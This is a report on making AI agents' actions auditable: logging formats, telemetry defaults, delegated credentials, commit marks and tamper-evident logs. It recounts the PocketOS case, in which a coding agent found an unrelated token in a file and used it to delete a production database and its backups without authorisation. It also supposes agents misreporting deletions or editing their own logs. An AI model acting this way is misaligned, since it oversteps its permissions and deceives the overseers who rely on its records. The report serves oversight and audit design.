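Nian and colleagues say a defensible verdict has five parts: the action, its context, the judgment of "complied" or "violated", who was responsible, and a guarantee that the evidence is intact. Each part depends on one condition, which has two measures.

The last column of the table below scores a poor log of the ten-record session. This log stores only completed tool calls, with the agent, the tool and the time but no arguments or results, in a database that staff can edit. Seven of the ten records (3, 4 and 6 to 10) describe actions relevant to the shop's rules, and the log keeps four of those seven.

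| Condition | Auditor's question | Measures | Score of the poor log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions with any entry; average share of the necessary fields in those entries | 4 of 7; 50%, if the auditor needs the tool, time, arguments and result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the session's phases that the record shows; total length of the phases it misses | 4 of 10, counting each record as a phase; 6 records |
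| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that an auditor can decide; delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it | 0 of 1; no violation to time |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of relevant actions with a complete chain back to the person who started them; average number of links recovered | 0 of 7; about 0.6 |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the evidence? | Level from 0 (staff can change entries unnoticed) to 3 (outsiders can verify signed entries); time needed to verify | Level 0; nothing to verify |

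The measures come in pairs because a log can score well on one and still have a serious gap. A log could have an entry for every action but omit all the arguments, so its coverage would be perfect and it would have almost no usable content. A record that shows 90% of a session's phases might be missing one step or a thousand.

Nian and colleagues call a session auditable if it meets a threshold on seven of the ten measures. The other three (the delay, the average number of links and the verification time) describe how good or how laborious the audit is. Each organisation has to set its own thresholds, and there is no evidence yet on what they should be. Nian and colleagues have not audited any single deployed system using all five conditions.

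The auditor can't calculate the share of actions that reached the log from the log alone, because it doesn't show the ones that are missing. The shop could compare its log with the database's own list of commands. It could also run a session with a known set of actions, including an unapproved deletion in a test system that the software treats as production, and check which of them were logged.

### A proposed standard format

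Companies currently log agents in different formats. Sharif (2026) proposes a common format in *Agent Audit Trail* and has submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual submission, which anyone can make, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The draft can be cited only as "work in progress", and the August 2026 version expires in February 2027.

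The format has twelve required fields, including the agent's identity and version, the session, the time, the type of action, its outcome and a link to the previous entry. The seven types of action are tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegations to other agents, escalations to a person or higher authority, errors, and events such as the start of a session.

The August version also requires each entry to show whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. This is an improvement, because a refusal logged only afterwards is no evidence that anything stopped the action. For AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the draft calls for one entry before any action that changes an outside system and another after it.

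The format records much less about the people instructing the agent than about the agent itself. No required field identifies the requester or contains the task, and there is no action type for an instruction from a person. An optional field records human overrides, including the reason and the person's pseudonym or role. An escalation entry identifies who received the question, but the format has no entry type for that person's answer.

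In the draft's example, an agent checks a £500 payment against a sanctions list, approves it with a stated confidence of 0.97 and sends the money. None of the session's six entries identifies a person who asked for the payment or approved it.

To protect privacy, Sharif also logs hashes of inputs and outputs instead of their text. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text. An auditor can check whether a text matches a hash, but cannot recover the text from the hash. An organisation that wants to keep the text has to store it in a separate system and link it to the log.

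With only the required fields, an auditor couldn't tell whether the rule about deletions had been followed. The entry for record 7 would contain the name of a tool and a hash of its arguments, so the auditor might not see that the command was a deletion. An earlier entry could show that the action was authorised, but not that a person authorised it. The format lets organisations add their own fields, so the shop could add a requester and an approver. But if other companies gave these fields different names, much of the benefit of a common format would be lost.

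### The Singapore guidance

The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities from an AI safety meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), lists auditability as one of ten principles. The report describes emerging practice, with input from AI developers, and is not a binding standard.

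Under this principle, developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. The traces should cover how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. Developers should also give users a way to see what an agent did for them. Deployers should adapt the logging to their circumstances, protect the logs and set up alerts. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their records consistent.

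The "inputs" entry would cover the engineer's request, but there is no separate entry for approvals. An organisation that recorded everything on the list could still be unable to tell whether someone had approved a deletion.

| What to record | Sharif's draft | Bengio and colleagues on auditability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calls and results | Required, with hashes of arguments and results | Parameters, outputs and outcomes |
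| Blocked attempts | "Denied" outcome, with optional reasons | No separate item, though traces include rejected plans |
| Task as worded | Optional hash of the input | Part of "inputs" |
| Standing instructions | Recommended hash of the agent's configuration | No separate item |
| A person's approval | No entry type | No separate item |
| What the approver saw | Optional hash of what the agent sent | No separate item |
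| Overrides | Optional field | No separate item |
| Reasoning trace | Optional hash | Included |

### What coding agents export by default

Claude Code and Codex can both send records of their work to a company's own monitoring system through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting logs and measurements from software. This export is off by default in both tools.

Anthropic provides separate switches for measurements, logs and traces in Claude Code. A trace groups the steps that follow from one prompt. Even with traces on, Claude Code leaves out the text of prompts, the details of tool inputs and the content that tools handle unless the company using it turns on further settings, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring* documentation. The main log fields for a prompt are its length, the session and the user's email address, according to *Claude Code*, a guide from the monitoring company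 Last9. For a permission decision, they are the tool, whether permission was given, and where the decision came from.

With these defaults, the shop would know that its engineer had typed an 80-character prompt, for example, but not that she wanted the payment fix released the same day. It would also know that someone or something had accepted a tool call, but not what was on the colleague's screen.

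The further settings also leave gaps. With content logging on, Claude Code stores the output of some tools, but only if the call succeeds. If a command fails, it records an error status but not the output, which an investigator may need. By default, it also cuts off text beyond 60 KB, though it stores the original length. To get the full system prompt, a company has to turn on a detailed tracing feature that is still in beta, and Anthropic has to give the company access before the feature works in ordinary interactive sessions.

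*Codex* also exports nothing by default, according to *Codex Telemetry*, a page of its documentation. Once a company turns on the export, each session starts with an entry that includes the approval policy, the sandbox settings and the connected tool servers, which cover part of what people permitted (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Observability*). By default, the prompt entry records the prompt's length but not its text. Vaughan also reported in April 2026 that Codex exported nothing when another program called it as a tool, so a company should check whether its version still has this gap.

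OpenAI's security staff use more data than the defaults provide. In *feat(otel): safe tracing*, a proposed change to the Codex code, owenlin0 (2026) explains that OpenAI uses the log export internally for security monitoring and deliberately includes tool calls, arguments, outputs and sometimes user content.

A file in the repository can also affect the export. Codex ignores telemetry settings in a project's own configuration file, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* page. In Claude Code, a repository can't turn the export on or redirect it, but it can turn off one kind of record unless the company has locked that setting centrally. A company that relies on the logs should therefore lock it.

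Some existing features help record both what an agent does and what people tell it. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, all events that follow from a single prompt share an identifier, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. Entries for permission decisions also include the permission mode and the verdict of any automated check, Anthropic says. These details help an auditor distinguish a person's decision from a program's.

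### How much text to keep

Short, coded fields are easy to search, and programs can test rules against them. Answering questions of judgement usually requires the full text. The shop should keep both, but it doesn't need the full text of everything. People's instructions and what approvers saw are short and hard to reconstruct, so they are worth keeping word for word. The arguments of any command that changes something are also worth keeping word for word. For a file already in version control, the name and version are enough.

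Storage cost is rarely a good reason to keep less. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would need 3.6 to 7.2 GB a year, excluding the text. Adding 20 KB of text to every record would bring the total to roughly 80 GB. At two US cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, storing a full year of records would cost less than $2 a month. Services that make logs searchable can charge many times more, so it makes sense to index only the short fields and keep the text in cheaper storage.

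Logging every request in full can waste a lot of space, however, because the harness usually sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. If each of *n* steps adds *k* kilobytes, storing each addition once takes *nk* kilobytes, while storing every request in full takes *kn*(*n* + 1)/2. For 200 steps of 5 KB each, that is 1 MB compared with about 100 MB.

Recording doesn't have to slow the agent much either. Nian and colleagues built Aegis, which checks each tool call before it runs and stores the arguments, output and decision. In their tests, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to reply. However, Aegis records only the agent and the session, not everyone further up the delegation chain.

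Whether to record reasoning traces is harder to decide. In the basket example, a trace might show that the agent took its 30-day limit from an old comment in the code, so the shop would know what to correct. But a trace may not reflect what produced the decision, and some providers supply only a summary or nothing. The shop should keep the traces it can get, label them as text the model produced, and make sure all its rules work without them, as the rule about deletions does.

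### Secrets and personal data

A full record can itself be dangerous. When the delivery-date agent copied 40,000 orders onto a test machine, a log of every tool result might have stored another copy of the customers' names and addresses. The agent deleted its copy when it finished, but the copy in the log would have remained. Passwords can also end up in logs if an agent opens a settings file. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs become targets for attackers and need their own protection.

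Sharif's format leaves out all text, which reduces this risk but makes many questions unanswerable. Hashes also protect short or predictable values only weakly. Anyone who suspects an entry contains a particular customer's phone number can hash that number and compare the two hashes.

It is better to filter the text before storing it. The software can replace a password with a label such as "production database password", so an auditor can still see which credential the agent used. For a bulk query, it can store the command and the number of rows instead of the rows themselves. Text that has to stay complete can go into a separate store that few people can open. Filters miss some secrets, so the shop also needs a way to remove them after they are stored.

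Nian and colleagues suggest similar measures, including selective recording, redaction and restricted access, but say they have not established which ones preserve enough detail for an audit. Their proposition about missing fields offers a partial test. Removing a customer's name from record 7 would not affect the rule about deletions. But if a filter removed the database's address and any other sign of whether it was the production or the test copy, the rule would become undecidable again, even with the administrator's approval in the record.

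## Linking each action to an agent, a person and a permission

When the furniture shop's agent deletes old baskets, the production database writes its own log entry. The database has no access to the conversation between the engineer and the agent. It identifies callers by their credentials, such as a password or an access token (a string of characters that a program sends instead of a password). A coding agent running on the engineer's laptop can often use her saved passwords and logged-in sessions. If it uses her database password, the log will record that she deleted 212,000 baskets.

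Her manager might then blame her for a command she never saw. She could also delete the baskets herself and say the agent did it, and the database's log would contain no evidence to disprove her claim.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says a third party should be able to verify that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action. The usual ways of giving an agent access differ in how much of this an auditor can prove.

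### Three ways to give an agent access

| Arrangement | Name in the database's log | What an auditor can prove from that log | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent shares the engineer's account | Engineer | Someone or something with her login ran the command | No setup, but the shop cannot cut off the agent without locking her out |
| The agent has its own account | Agent | The agent's account ran the command, but not who asked for it | Accounts to create, restrict and close |
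| The agent has a delegated credential | Engineer and agent | The agent ran the command on her behalf, within stated limits | A service that issues the credentials, and systems that can check and log both names |

With a shared account, an auditor can sometimes identify the actor by comparing the database's log with the harness's. If both contain the same command at 09:16, the agent probably ran it. The comparison only works if the harness logged everything, and it gets harder when several agents share one key. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities.

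A separate account lets the shop give the agent less access than the engineer has. But if eight engineers use the same agent, the database's log will show the same account for all of them. The shop also has to decide what counts as one agent. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the agent as configured with a system prompt and tools, and the running process. They note that one configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. An auditor could identify which of Tuesday's sessions deleted the baskets if each session had its own credential, but not if they all shared the configuration's account.

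Delegated credentials usually build on OAuth, a standard for letting a program act for a user without the user's password. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes how a company can use token exchange to keep a record of both the user and the agent. The agent obtains a token for the user, sends it to the company's login service, and gets back a second token for the system it needs to call. This second token has one field for the user's identity and another for the agent's. The login service signs it, so the receiving system can detect any change.

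The login service must check that the first token belongs to this agent's application. According to *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, the most common mistake is to check that the token belongs to the destination system instead.

Even a correct token proves only that the engineer let the agent act for her within certain limits. It doesn't contain her instructions, so an auditor who wants to know whether she asked for a cutoff of 30 days or a year still needs the instruction record. The token should include the session's identifier, and the database should log that identifier, so that the auditor can find the record.

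### Following a delegation chain

Suppose the shop has a second agent that handles all releases. Once the colleague has approved the nightly basket job, the coding agent asks the release agent to put it into production. Without delegated credentials, the chain might work like this:

1. The engineer logs in and tells the coding agent to release the job. The harness knows who she is.
2. The coding agent sends the release agent a message asking it to release the job. The message may mention the engineer, but anyone could type her name, and the release agent cannot check it.
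3. The release agent calls the cloud service that runs the shop's software, using its own permanent key. The cloud service checks the key, releases the job and logs the release agent's name.

The cloud service's log is accurate, but it has no link to the engineer because the coding agent passed on the task at step 2 without proof of who had authorised it. An auditor would have to reconstruct the chain from three logs, and if two engineers had requested releases in the same minute, the times might not show whose request led to which release.

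With token exchange, an agent swaps its token for a narrower one before each hand-off:

| Token | On behalf of | Acting | Permission | Valid for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held by the coding agent | Engineer | Coding agent | Release the nightly job and read its logs | 30 minutes |
| Sent to the release agent | Engineer | Coding agent | Release the nightly job | 10 minutes |
| Sent to the cloud service | Engineer | Release agent, called by the coding agent | Release version 1 of the nightly job | 2 minutes |

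The cloud service can now log the engineer and both agents. The release agent no longer needs a permanent key, and a thief who copied the last token could use it for only two minutes, and only to release one version of one job.

Permissions do not narrow automatically when one agent hands work to another. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that a token can list everyone in the chain without reducing anyone's authority. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that under OAuth's "on-behalf-of" method, an agent may even request and receive more access than the agent before it had. It proposes enforcing *K*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *K*ᵢ at every hand-off, where *K*ᵢ is the set of permissions at step *i*, so the release agent can never hold a permission that the coding agent lacked.

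*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, turns this into checks a program can run. Each step in the chain lists who granted the permission, to whom, when and for what. The receiving system confirms that the steps are in time order, that whoever received permission in one step granted it in the next, and that no step added permissions. An auditor could repeat these checks months later if the shop had stored the contents of the tokens. A thief can't use expired tokens, so storing them carries little risk.

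No finished standard covers all of this yet. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single hand-off well, but that nothing ready for production verifies longer chains. Token exchange also needs a login service that every agent can reach, which is awkward if the second agent belongs to another company. *HDP* (2026) proposes a single record that travels with the task. Each agent adds an entry, and anyone can verify the whole chain offline. *AIP* (2026) points out that an agent cannot narrow the permissions in an ordinary signed token without getting a new token issued.

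*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only two papers on identity and credential delegation. One of them argues that a single unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it. For example, if the shop's release agent went back to using its permanent key, the cloud service would no longer receive the engineer's name, even if the coding agent had handled its own token carefully.

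A valid chain also leaves some misconduct undetected. An agent that obeys a stranger's text in a fault report has the same token as one that obeys the engineer. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of a token that allows an agent to read documents and send email. Each permission is harmless alone, but together they let the agent send a confidential document to an outsider. To catch this, a system must check the agent's earlier actions in the session as well as its current request.

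Short expiry times also cause a problem for an agent that works overnight, because it will outlast its token. The shop has to decide whether the agent can renew the token without asking anyone. If it can renew indefinitely, the expiry time still limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy, but it no longer limits the agent.

### The PocketOS deletion

None of these precautions helps much if the agent can pick up a more powerful credential somewhere else. This happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

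Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's cloud host, Railway. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed destructive operations, including deleting volumes.

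The agent sent Railway a single request, which took nine seconds to delete the volume that held the production database. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so the request deleted them too. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

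*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's account of the incident for Railway, says that the customer got all its data back. It adds that Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* quotes Crane confirming the recovery on 27 April. Techzine reported that the data could not be fully recovered, but Railway's and Crane's statements contradict this.

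Press accounts also disagree about what PocketOS had asked the agent to do. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* follows Crane and describes the task as routine work in a test environment. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes the task as "infrastructure optimisation" and says that the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources".

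The differences affect who is responsible. If somebody told the agent to clean up unused resources, PocketOS had authorised it to delete something, and the dispute is about how far that permission went. If the task was only to fix a problem in staging, nobody had authorised any deletion. Abdelwahab gives Crane's version some support, writing that nobody told the agent to delete a database. The agent also said this when Crane questioned it, but an agent's later explanation is weak evidence. The original task would be the most useful evidence, but Crane's post does not quote it.

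### Being able to act and being authorised to act

Abdelwahab says Railway authenticated the PocketOS deletion command and carried it out as it would have for an automated release job. This contradicts a commentary on the legal site Mondaq, which calls the command "unauthenticated". The token was valid, so the agent was able to delete the volume. But the deletion was authorised only if someone entitled to permit it had done so, and by Crane's account nobody had.

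A successful login therefore isn't evidence of permission. An auditor at PocketOS would need to compare the deletion command with the token's intended purpose (managing domains), the agent's task and any approval for the deletion. If only the host's record of a valid token survived, it would look as if Crane had chosen to make the deletion.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have limited the token. Crane says Railway's tokens had no scopes, so each had full power. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, and for one project or one of its environments, along with OAuth access for outside applications. He says this token had account-wide access, the broadest kind, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

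Narrower tokens might still not have saved the database. Abdelwahab describes account, workspace and project tokens as restricting where a token works, but he mentions no way to restrict which operations it allows. A token limited to staging would have stopped the agent. But if Crane needed to manage the live service's domains, he would have needed a production token, which might also have been able to delete production volumes. A permission limited to domain changes would have been safer, as would a token that expired when the domain work was done.

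Giving the agent its own account would not have been enough either, because the agent used a token it found in a file. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs that keep credentials away from agents. A separate program holds the credentials, checks whether the agent has permission for an operation and carries it out for the agent. This protects a company only if the company also removes old tokens from every file the agent can read.

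Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) has since announced that customers have 48 hours to undo volume deletions made through its programming interface, as they already did for deletions made on its website. Railway's staff already knew that the interface lacked this protection. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that deletions through the interface were immediate and permanent.

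Railway also documents a command for deleting files that will not run when an AI agent calls it. Such a rule works only if the agent can be recognised as one. The PocketOS agent sent its request directly, using a token that belonged to a person's account, and Abdelwahab says Railway's interface responded as it would to any other program.

### Marking code that an agent wrote

In a code repository, the only record of an agent's identity may be a line of text. Git, the most widely used version control system, attaches an author's name and email address to each commit (a saved set of changes). It takes these from the machine's settings, so commits made by an agent on an engineer's machine carry the engineer's name unless the agent adds a mark of its own.

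*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes how coding agents mark their work. Most often, the engineer remains the author and the agent adds a line to the commit message that begins "Co-authored-by:". Less commonly, the agent appears as the author. Some agents also add a line such as "Generated by: Claude". The co-author line is the most useful to an auditor because the commit then names both the person and the agent. When the agent is the only author, the auditor has to find the requester's name elsewhere.

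Marks are reliable when they are present. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) checked 500 marked commits by hand and found that all 500 were correctly classified as agents' work. However, *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) treats a mark as a declaration, since nobody verifies who wrote the code. It also warns that a mark can be lost when a project merges changes. Some projects combine several commits into one and write a new message, which can remove the mark.

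Missing marks are hard to count because an unmarked agent commit looks like a person's. The clearest measurement comes from a mathematics project in which agents are known to have made every commit. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports that 788 of the project's 2,778 commits (28.4%) had any mark of an agent. The other 1,990 appeared under people's names alone. Early in the project, agents running on the researchers' own machines used the Git credentials they found there. The team set up separate accounts and co-author lines later. This is one project, and its rate may be unusual, but agents at many companies will also use people's credentials by default.

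Other studies found that people rarely disclose AI use, but did not measure how often they use it. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined pull requests from 2026 in 19 scientific software projects. In the median quantum computing project, 0.43% of pull requests included a disclosure, compared with 4.56% in the median mainstream project. All eight mainstream projects ask contributors to disclose AI use, but only three of the eleven quantum projects do, which may explain some of the difference. *AgenTag* (2026) found that at least 5% of the pull requests labelled as human in a widely used research dataset disclosed an agent's help in their text.

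Marks are also easy to change or turn off. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its mark with any text and that Cursor lets them disable it. In Visual Studio Code, the default for naming Copilot as co-author changed in three consecutive releases. If a company's measured share of agent-written code changes from one quarter to the next, a changed setting could therefore be the cause.

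Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software could recognise agents' commits without the marks. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 public repositories, hid the marks and trained detectors on the rest. Given one agent commit and one human commit at random, the best detector ranked the agent's higher about 86% of the time. But only about 6% of the commits in the test were marked as agents', so even a modest rate of false alarms among the human commits produced more false alarms than correct detections. At best, about a third of the commits that a detector flagged were labelled as agents' work. The true share may be somewhat higher, because some commits labelled human were probably unmarked agent commits.

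The detectors also relied heavily on the length of the commit message. In a typical repository, Claude Code's messages had a median of 73 words, compared with 10 for people's. An engineer could remove much of that signal by telling the agent to be brief. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help decide which commits to review first, but tools need to record the author at the time of the commit.

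The author's name also affects who can approve a change. Code-hosting services such as GitHub stop people from approving their own pull requests, which is one way to enforce separation of duties. If the shop's agent opens a pull request through the engineer's account, she can't approve it. Giving the agent its own account would improve the shop's log but weaken its review, because the engineer could then approve the change as if she were an independent reviewer, even though she set the task.

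To avoid this, the rule has to compare the approver with the requester as well as with the author. The shop could add an automatic check that looks up the session behind each pull request, finds the person who gave the agent its task and refuses to count that person's approval. If the session has no named requester, the check should block the release until someone establishes who asked for the change.

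## Protecting the record from loss and alteration

The shop's check on self-approval depends on the session record. If the engineer can edit that record, she can name a colleague as the requester and then approve the change herself. Several things can go wrong with a record, and they need different defences:

- The agent changes its own log. A coding agent with a command line can usually edit any file that the engineer's account can edit, which may include the log that the harness keeps on her laptop.
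- An administrator edits the log afterwards, perhaps to remove an approval that now looks careless.
- The shop withholds part of the log from a customer, an auditor or a court.
- The software never captured an event, because it crashed or because the agent's action took a route that nobody was monitoring.

Cryptography helps a lot with edits, somewhat with withholding, and hardly at all with events that nobody captured.

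### Hash chains

Changing one letter of a text gives it a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under a modern hash function such as SHA-256. A hash chain uses this to tie records together. The software computes each record's hash from the record and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ || *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is record number *i*, *H* is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of text end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so *h*₀ is a fixed starting value.

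Three records from the basket session might form the chain below. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters, while real SHA-256 hashes have 64.

| *i* | Record *r*ᵢ | Stored hash *h*ᵢ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Engineer: "Make it a year." | *H*(*h*₀ \|\| *r*₁) = 7c2e |
| 2 | Administrator approves deleting 212,000 baskets | *H*(7c2e \|\| *r*₂) = b94d |
| 3 | Agent deletes 212,000 baskets | *H*(b94d \|\| *r*₃) = 15a8 |

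Suppose someone later changes the number in record 2 to 640,000. An auditor who recalculates the hash of record 2 now gets 3f60, which doesn't match the stored b94d. The editor could replace the stored b94d with 3f60, but the hash of record 3 depends on the hash of record 2, so it would now be 82d1 instead of 15a8. If the editor also replaces 15a8 with 82d1, all the hashes match again, and only someone with a separate copy of 15a8 can tell that the history has changed.

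Deleting record 3 is even easier, because records 1 and 2 still match their hashes and nothing in them shows that a third record existed. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports this gap in a short test of its own log. The test detected changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or arguments, but not the deletion of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

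Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a prototype that turns each tool call into a structured entry and protects it in several layers. It is unrelated to the Copilot tool with a similar name. They tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two. A hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those at the final entry. The edits must have left the later hashes unchanged, because a chain with every hash recalculated would have passed.

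A hash chain therefore lets the shop protect one short code, the latest hash, instead of every record. The shop has to keep that hash where nobody who can edit the log can reach it.

### Signatures and Merkle trees

A digital signature makes recalculating the chain harder. The recording software signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An administrator who can edit the log but cannot use the private key cannot produce replacement entries that pass this check.

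Signed entries reach the highest of the four integrity levels that Nian and colleagues define, but whoever controls the signing key, which may be the shop itself, can still rewrite the record and sign the new version. The shop also has to sign entries from the start because, as Nian and colleagues point out, a signature added later cannot show that nobody changed the record before then.

When one agent hands a task to another, both can sign the same record of the hand-off, as in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026). If the shop's release agent belonged to a contractor, neither company could later deny its part or change the terms on its own.

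Checking one entry in a long hash chain is slow because the auditor needs every entry between it and a trusted hash. A Merkle tree makes this faster. The software hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. With four records, the shop can prove that record 3 belongs to the tree by supplying the record, the hash of record 4, and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The auditor calculates the root from these and compares it with a trusted copy.

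The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each level has half as many hashes as the one below. For a million records, that makes about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. This way, the sofa customer could check the entry about her own payment without seeing anybody else's.

*Right to History* tested Merkle proofs in a prototype called PunkGo, which records agents' actions on a person's own computer. A proof for one of 10,000 entries contained 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. The prototype loads every hash from storage before generating a proof, so generating this one took about 19 milliseconds, and a planned test with 100,000 entries proved impractical. A busy company therefore could not use PunkGo unchanged, though the fault lies in the prototype rather than in Merkle trees.

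### Anchoring the log outside the company

Anchoring means giving the latest hash or root to an outsider at regular intervals. If the shop later rewrites anything the anchor covers, its log will no longer match the value the outsider holds. An append-only log that the shop runs itself may reveal tampering, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders still have to trust the shop.

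Anchoring also exposes a deployer that keeps two histories. The shop could show its auditor one log and the customer's bank another, each with valid hashes and signatures. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated this at ten positions. They detected none of the false histories without an anchor and all ten with one, because each produced a root that differed from the published root.

The shop could put an anchor in several places. A timestamping service signs the hash together with the time it arrived. A transparency log is a public, append-only list like the ones browsers use to check website certificates. A public blockchain can also hold the anchor, and the parties don't have to agree in advance on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour the blockchain only where no such agreement exists. They consider a hash chain enough for internal audits if it is kept on storage that nobody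 can overwrite, and they think a timestamping service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for companies that have already chosen an auditor. They base these recommendations on who has to trust whom, and did not test the alternatives against each other. For a dispute over a sofa, sending a root to the shop's outside accountants every hour would probably be enough.

With the blockchain version, anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated these costs by measuring the computing work on a test network and assuming fees, which fluctuate. Larger batches cost less but leave entries exposed for longer. With batches of 100 and one entry a second, someone who takes over the machine could rewrite up to 100 seconds of history. A dishonest deployer could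 also delay an anchor, so an outside party has to watch for late ones.

An auditor can also use anchors to detect some kinds of withholding. If the shop hands over selected entries with valid Merkle proofs, the auditor knows those entries are genuine but not whether the shop left out others. If the auditor instead demands every entry between two anchors, a missing one breaks the chain. The shop can still refuse to hand over entries, but the auditor will see that it has refused.

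These measures cannot recover a lost log. If the shop loses its only copy, the anchor proves that a log existed but not what it contained. The shop therefore needs a second copy that nobody can delete with the credentials for the first.

### What protection costs

Like recording in general, these protections add little time to a session, but their figures are hard to compare because each covers different work:

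| System | What the time covers | Median per action | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Structuring the entry, hashing it, building the tree and preparing the anchor | 0.048 ms | 30 runs of 10,000 synthetic events on one Apple computer |
| *Right to History* | Checking permission, storing the entry and updating the tree | 0.7 to 1.3 ms | 200 runs for each type of action on one Windows PC |
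| Nian and colleagues | Extracting the arguments, sending them to a checking service, assessing risk and applying rules | 8.3 ms | 1,000 calls in a row |

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 0.020 milliseconds for plain logging, and their protection added about 0.028 milliseconds. About one entry in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch and the software had to sign the anchor. When they replayed 38 real events from five coding sessions, the protection added about 0.014 milliseconds to each.

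The 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis is mostly the time it takes to check each call, since the steps Nian and colleagues list in their timing do not include hashing or signing. Five per cent of calls took more than 14.7 milliseconds. In separate tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools.

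Storage usually takes longer than cryptography. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) found that writing a chained entry took 0.039 to 0.056 milliseconds in memory but 6.34 milliseconds in a working product that saved it to a database, though the second figure comes from only 20 writes. *Right to History* also attributes most of PunkGo's time to storage, which limits it to about 400 actions a second, plenty for one person's agents.

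Some designs avoid the wait by letting the agent continue while the log entry is still in memory. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) does this, and reports that updating the hash chain takes less than 0.015 milliseconds and a signature takes about 0.1 milliseconds. But a crash can destroy unsaved entries, and investigators often want the entries from just before a crash. The shop can accept that risk when the agent is only reading a file. When the agent is about to delete production data, the software should save the entry before the deletion, and stop the agent if it can't.

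### What a valid chain cannot prove

If the agent deletes 640,000 baskets but reports deleting 212,000, and the recorder accepts that number without checking it, the recorder will hash the false number, add it to the chain, sign it and anchor it. Every later check of the chain will pass, because these checks test whether anyone changed the entry, not whether it was true.

*Right to History* acknowledges that PunkGo does not check whether the result an agent submits matches what happened. The agent runs the command itself and then submits the result, and PunkGo checks only that the result has the right fields in the right format. The entry is still useful because it fixes what the agent claimed and when, so the agent cannot change its account after someone finds the database's own log.

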